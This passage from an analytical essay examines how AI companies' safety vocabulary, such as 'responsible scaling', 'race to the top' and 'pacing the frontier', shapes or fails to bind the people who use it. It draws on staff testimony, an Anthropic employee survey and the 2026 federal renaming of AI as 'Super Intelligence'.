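Three people who chose to post are not a representative sample of the staff, though, and Marks was giving his impression of his colleagues. If senior people are more worried, that may be because the most worried people joined first. Huamani also mentions a suspicion that AI companies talk up the danger to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon denied that his fears were a "marketing stunt", and Hubinger's admission that there was no plan seems unlikely to have been meant as advertising, because it came shortly before the company sold shares to the public.

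Hubinger's estimate is close to those from people outside the companies. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question specified that people lose control of advanced AI. Hubinger is somewhat more pessimistic, since his figure covers only ten years, but it isn't obvious that he got an unusual view of the danger from Anthropic.

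### Why worried people stay

The replies don't explain why people who see a serious chance of human extinction keep working on the technology. Their vocabulary might be part of the reason, if the word "race" makes a pause less appealing.

Karnofsky's argument against pausing alone is a useful test of this effect because it uses the metaphor. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that the leader in a race has the most credibility when proposing a draw, whereas a company that stopped alone would look deluded and encourage its rivals. Without the metaphor, the argument is that other companies will take a proposal to stop more seriously if it comes from whoever is ahead. That may be wrong, but it is no less persuasive in plain words, so the word "race" doesn't seem to add much to the argument.

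Even though he uses the metaphor, he still thinks about pausing, and he has a private document on when he thinks a unilateral pause would be right. He has kept the phrase "race to the top" but changed his mind about how such a race works. He used to expect companies to compete over the text of their policies. He now thinks that "truly bought-in employees" at some companies do good things in the spirit of a policy, and that rivals then copy the visible results.

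Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Coxon knew the second reason and rejected it, but another employee could find it convincing without having heard a slogan.

Pay is another explanation. Habryka says the senior employees he had in mind are now worth at least tens of millions of dollars, and often billions. When Coxon resigned, Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. People with that much at stake have an obvious motive to conclude that staying is right. But pay is a poor explanation for the contrast Coxon drew between the two companies. OpenAI was preparing its own listing, reportedly at more than $1 trillion, so its staff also had a lot to gain. If Coxon was right that they were less worried than Anthropic's staff, something other than money probably made the difference.

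Selection is the most likely explanation for these employees' fear. Before joining Anthropic, Hubinger spent three years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose president, Soares, has long warned about extinction. Hubinger almost certainly brought his fear with him. Karnofsky writes that many Anthropic employees are socially integrated into the AI safety community, where people discussed these dangers long before the company existed. Selection can also explain why the worried people who remain accept the strategy, since those who come to reject it can leave, as Coxon did.

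Vocabulary is the weakest of these explanations, at least for the people who have spoken publicly, because it is the only one with no testimony or background evidence behind it. It could still matter for people who arrive with no settled view, but they are also less likely to argue publicly about company strategy.

### Anthropic's survey of its staff

Surveys can reach employees who don't post online. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the expectations of Anthropic's staff with those of US adults on five topics: what AI will be able to do, how widely people will adopt it, how independently it will work, how much time it will save, and how easily workers who lose their jobs will find new ones.

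A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that 1,334 employees from every department responded to an internal poll on August 9–12. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults later that month through an opt-in online panel.

| Expectation or experience | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
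| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% (employed adults) | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030 | 5% (workers) | over half |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% (those who use AI at work) | 59% |

The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. In both, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues therefore think staff have had a different experience of AI, and doubt that staff have a different theory of the labor market.

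A companion study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), found that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Someone who sees this every day has good reason to expect rapid progress, whatever her company calls its safety policy.

The comparison is imperfect because adults could answer "don't know", while staff could only skip a question. Between 12% and 21% of adults chose "don't know", depending on the question, and Sacher and colleagues left these answers out. If those adults had counted as not expecting a Nobel-level discovery, the 39% would have fallen to between 31% and 34%, widening the gap. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September with 7,613 adults, the figure rose to 44%. Both changes are much too small to explain a gap of about 50 points.

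The survey reveals much less about framing. Its five topics don't include catastrophic risk, pausing or the companies' terms. An employee who expects AI to make Nobel-level discoveries by 2030 might consider that wonderful, terrifying or both. Sacher and colleagues questioned staff only once, so they can't tell whether employees already expected rapid progress before joining.

The results are still relevant to the strategy, because someone who expects powerful AI within a few years will find it easier to believe that a rival will build it if Anthropic doesn't. Nine in ten employees at least expect powerful AI that soon. Experience and hiring could each have produced that expectation without the vocabulary.

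Anthropic could use the survey to test wording by describing the same delay as a "pause" to half its staff and as "pacing" to the other half. With 1,334 people, the experiment would detect an effect of the average size for metaphors only about half the time. A reliable test would need roughly twice as many people, so several companies would probably have to take part. Anthropic could also follow individual employees over time to see how their beliefs change. Wilmers and colleagues already used this approach to see how employees' output changed as they adopted new AI tools.

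## What the terms share, and whether using one commits the speaker

All six terms suit a company that is building AI and intends to continue. They differ in how much they presuppose and in how well their original meanings have lasted.

| Term | What it takes for granted | What it leaves unnamed | Whether its meaning moved between 2023 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible scaling | The company is scaling | Not scaling | Yes. Anthropic removed the promise to pause, except in two narrow cases |
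| Iterative deployment | The company releases models, and another round will follow | Never releasing a model, or never training it | Somewhat. By 2026 OpenAI also used it for a trial among its own staff |
| Preparedness | Very little, though it suggests a danger from outside | Preventing the danger by not building the model | Slightly. OpenAI kept its thresholds but stopped tracking persuasion |
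| Race to the top | There is a race, at least when people say "the race to the top" | Dropping out, and regulation | Yes. The reward was permission to keep scaling, and became staff and customers |
| Frontier safety | There is a frontier, which the word suggests will advance | Leaving the frontier where it is | Slightly. Google DeepMind's framework dates from 2024 and has since added lower levels of danger |
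| Pacing the frontier | AI development continues at some speed | Stopping | Yes, within four months, from having tools to slow down to a proposed law |

Scaling, racing and pacing are things a company does while it develops AI, and "iterative" implies that another model will follow, so all four terms presuppose continued development. "Preparedness" and "frontier safety" presuppose it only because of who uses them. Britain's AI Security Institute works on both without building frontier models, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind use the terms in the titles of documents about what to do with the next model.

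None of the six terms refers to a decision not to build something. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies do provide for stopping, but only until certain conditions are met.

A title that assumes AI development will continue isn't sinister in itself. An airline's safety manual assumes that planes will fly, and nobody thinks the manual is hiding anything. That assumption is harmless because hardly anyone wants to end air travel. The assumption about AI is in dispute, since the AI Futures Project and others seriously want companies to stop AI development, at least for a while.

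The terms differ more in whether anyone can check them. "Responsible scaling", "preparedness" and "frontier safety" each refer to a published procedure, so an outsider can ask whether a company ran its tests on time or turned on its safeguards before release. With "iterative deployment", it is easy to see whether a company released models in steps, but much harder to tell whether it learned enough between releases. "Race to the top" expresses a hope about how rivals will behave, and Anthropic hasn't specified what would count as failure. "Pacing the frontier" began as an aim, though some of the measures people now attach to it, such as a 14-day wait, are easy to check.

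Someone could disprove an employee's claim that "We followed the Preparedness Framework" by pointing to a specific requirement the company didn't meet. "We're leading the race to the top" is harder to disprove, even though it is a much larger claim about the industry.

### How people can be bound by words they didn't choose

Anyone who says "the race to the top" lets her listeners take it as agreed that there is a race. Unless she adds that she doesn't believe there is one, it would be odd for her to object when they reason from that assumption. In this limited sense, she is committed to what the phrase presupposes.

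Her listeners may be in the same position without having said anything, because Lewis's rule of accommodation requires only that nobody objects. If four of the ten people in a meeting privately doubt that the company should be racing, but none of them objects to the phrase, each of the four sees nine colleagues who appear to accept it. Each might conclude that they are alone and be less likely to speak up next time. The July statement was partly a remedy for this problem.

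Objecting to a phrase is also difficult because disputing it takes minutes, far longer than saying it, and holds up a meeting about something else. Someone who objects every time becomes tiresome, but if she objects once and then stops, her colleagues may think they have persuaded her. Cohn had a different problem among the nuclear strategists, who took her for a simpleton when she avoided their terms.

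The other argument concerns options that have no name in the company's vocabulary. Employees know words like "stop" and "ban," but campaigners use them, so an employee who uses them to raise an option in a planning meeting also seems to be taking the campaigners' side. By using "pace," the July signers were able to raise a related option without giving that impression.

These arguments show that a vocabulary can constrain people during a conversation and keep a proposal off the agenda. That matters even if nobody's beliefs change, as with NASA's labels for falling foam. But being constrained in this way is very different from accepting the company's strategy. A person can go along with talk of a race for an hour and help decide which risk report to publish first while still believing that the company should not exist.

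### Critics who say "RSP"

Critics of responsible scaling policies have called them "RSPs" for years, which is the clearest evidence that using a term doesn't commit the speaker to what it implies. Habryka, who thinks the name suggests three false things, uses it constantly. The abbreviation probably makes this easier, because most people who say "RSP" are no longer thinking about the word "responsible".

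A shared name for these policies is also useful to critics. After OpenAI chose "preparedness" for its own framework, people who followed the policies argued online about what to call them as a group. One participant didn't care which name won, as long as there was one. He thought even people who doubted the value of RSPs should want a specific name for them, to distinguish them from a later, better kind of voluntary policy that they might support. A more skeptical participant found this convincing and tried to work out what the policies had in common. The list included heavy reliance on testing models and two unstated assumptions, that development should continue until somebody finds evidence of danger and that executives would decide when safeguards were good enough.

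This is roughly the reverse of what the argument from accommodation predicts. The shared name let a skeptic collect several companies' documents, compare them and make their unstated assumptions explicit, which would have been hard without a name for what the documents had in common.

Critics can also use a flattering name against the company that chose it, as Coxon did with "responsibly" when he resigned. Staff can use the text of a policy the same way inside the company, as Karnofsky's colleagues did when someone wanted to weaken a safeguard. Quoting a policy to stop a manager from doing something does not commit an employee to the manager's account of why the company should exist.

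A safety policy's text gives staff most of their leverage, so a company that keeps the policy's name but removes the promise takes most of that leverage away. The critics who use "RSP" (responsible scaling policy) without harm have spent years thinking about what is wrong with it, so they are poor evidence of how the term affects a recruit who hears it in her first week.

### The search for a generic name

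In the online argument about names, one person wanted the forum LessWrong to file all such policies under "Preparedness Frameworks", with a note that Anthropic used a worse label. Another suggested calling them "tiered" or "iterated" scaling policies, which would drop the self-praise and keep the idea that more capable models need stronger protections. A third replied that everyone he knew already said "RSP". He was happy to debate terminology occasionally, but thought people who wanted to be understood should use the standard word. He predicted that usage would change only if METR or several AI companies tried to change it together.

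His advice shows why using a term is such weak evidence of agreement. People mostly choose a word because their listeners know it. Someone who insists on her own term for every policy she dislikes will spend much of her time explaining what she means.

In 2023 the British government offered another generic name, "responsible capability scaling", which keeps the flattering adjective. One writer used the term, shortened to "RCS", throughout a long essay arguing that these policies were a poor basis for regulation, and using it doesn't seem to have softened his criticism. He complained that the policies create a norm under which companies may keep scaling more or less indefinitely if they run certain tests and add certain protections, and he thought the formal risk management of other industries had clear advantages.

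METR, which did much to spread the term "responsible scaling policies", later settled on "frontier AI safety policies" as its label for the whole group. The later label still directs attention to the newest models, but it no longer implies that they will keep getting bigger. A company that resolved never to train another large model could publish that decision as a frontier AI safety policy without the title seeming strange. "Safety" here names the subject, as it does in "fire safety", and doesn't imply that the company performs well.

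Neutral terms also have a drawback. "Frontier AI safety policy" described Anthropic's policy when it contained a promise to pause, and it still does now that the promise is gone. The term is too broad to make dropping the promise embarrassing, as Habryka's "Conditional Pause Commitments" might have done. The term with the fewest assumptions is therefore not always the best one for a critic to use.

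### "Super Intelligence" by order

A federal renaming offers a test from outside the AI companies. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order borrows the existing legal definition of AI, so for now the two terms cover the same systems. The law firm Wiley points out in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their old wording unless they are amended. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress to consider.

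The borrowed definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives people have set, so it includes spam filters. In the AI industry, however, "superintelligence" means something that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field.

The White House openly chose the new term for its connotations. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes its explanation that the term better captures the "promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. But connotations are hard to control, and Trump himself said in December that "sometimes it might be too super" and that people would have to be a little careful.

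Federal employees' use of "SI" is almost no evidence of what they think, because they were told to use it. Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy", which makes the risk of objecting unusually clear. Compliance has been fast in some places and patchy in others, though the remaining uses of "AI" look more like habit than resistance. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) counted 45 uses of "AI" and none of "Super Intelligence" on the government's AI.gov site on October 2. By October 29 the site had a new title and no longer used "AI". But Giella found a State Department page that introduces a program as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times further down. Half of the twelve projects in an Energy Department announcement about "Super Intelligence for science" had "AI" in their names.

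People outside the executive branch were free to choose which term to use, so their choices are more informative. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Elon Musk, who was under no obligation to use the new term, wrote "Super Intelligence (fka AI)", short for "formerly known as", which is a reasonable way to adopt a term while making sure that people understand it. In a television interview in November, Trump said "SI, as I call it" while the interviewer kept saying "AI", and they understood each other. A listener with nothing to lose can decline to adopt a speaker's term without disrupting the conversation.

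The renaming is therefore a good example of using a term without commitment, but it is also the best example of the opposite worry, that losing a word makes an option harder to raise. Senator Bernie Sanders has called on Congress to ban superintelligence. A federal official would have trouble discussing that proposal in the government's new vocabulary, because the order defines "Super Intelligence" so broadly that a ban on it would cover spam filters. She would have to explain at length what Sanders meant or find another word. Representative Ted Lieu seems to have seen the problem. He said that Congress would not use "SI" for AI in general, and would keep the term for frontier models that are close to superintelligence or have reached it.

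Nobody appears to have measured whether the new name has changed what officials think about AI. Conditions for a study are unusually good because federal and Californian officials are under opposite orders about what to call the same systems. But the two groups also differ in many other ways, including their politics, so a single survey would reveal little about the name's effect. Researchers would learn more by following people who move from one government to the other.

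### When the speaker had a choice

These cases suggest that a word reveals more about a speaker when she could easily have used a different one. A federal employee who writes "SI" is following an order. An Anthropic employee who says "RSP" is using the title of a document, and any other name would confuse people. But an employee who says "race to the top" when she could just as easily have said "other companies may copy us" reveals a little more about how she sees the industry, though she may just like the phrase.

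Using "responsible scaling" or "pacing" commits a speaker only to the presupposition that AI companies are developing AI, which the people trying to stop them believe too. The strategy behind each term includes further claims about what rivals would do, how quickly people can correct mistakes, and whether the company's presence makes the world safer. These claims don't follow from the name, so a speaker needs some other reason to accept them. But she may have absorbed them without noticing, which is worth guarding against.

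### Restating the sentence without the term

One kind of guard is to replace a term with its definition, which is easy to demonstrate with "Super Intelligence" because the order defines it. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* opens with "America is in a race for *Super Intelligence.*" Under the legal definition, America is in a race for machines that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, which it has had for decades. The sentence only makes sense if readers use the industry's more ambitious meaning, and in that case the goal of the race is something Sanders wants to outlaw.

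Company terms don't come with a legal definition, but a reader can do much the same thing with them:

1. Replace the term with a plain description of what it refers to, leaving out any praise or metaphor.
2. See whether the rest of the sentence still follows. If it doesn't, write down what you would have to add.
3. Find out whether anyone has argued for the addition.

Suppose an OpenAI employee says, "The Preparedness Framework requires us to halt development of a Critical model until we've specified adequate safeguards." In plain words, OpenAI's published rules require it to stop developing any model above its highest danger threshold until it has specified safeguards that meet its own standard. The plain version is clumsier but makes the same claim, and OpenAI can still keep the rule or break it. The plain version also makes it easier to notice that OpenAI writes the standard.

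Suppose an Anthropic employee says, "We have to stay at the frontier to keep the race to the top going." Without the two terms, this becomes "We have to keep building AI as capable as anyone's so that other companies go on copying our precautions." This wording makes it clearer that "have to" is justified only if rivals would stop copying a company that had fallen behind, which is more than Amodei claims.

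A second gap is more serious. Even if staying at the frontier keeps rivals copying Anthropic's precautions, that is a reason to stay only if those precautions reduce the danger more than Anthropic's own progress increases it. Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree about whether they do. The employee may have a good answer, but her original sentence sounded like a remark about tactics, so she didn't need one.

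The check is easy to abuse. A hostile reader could restate "stay at the frontier" as "keep building machines that might kill everyone" and then object that the sentence sounds terrible without its euphemism. The restatement should be one that the person who used the term would accept. The same check should apply to critics' slogans. "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" doesn't specify what a safe one would do, and the people who signed that statement would give incompatible answers.

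It also catches only what a sentence assumes, not what it leaves out. The remark about the Preparedness Framework passed, yet it doesn't indicate that OpenAI could decide never to build such a model. To notice that, the reader has to ask what else the company could have done.
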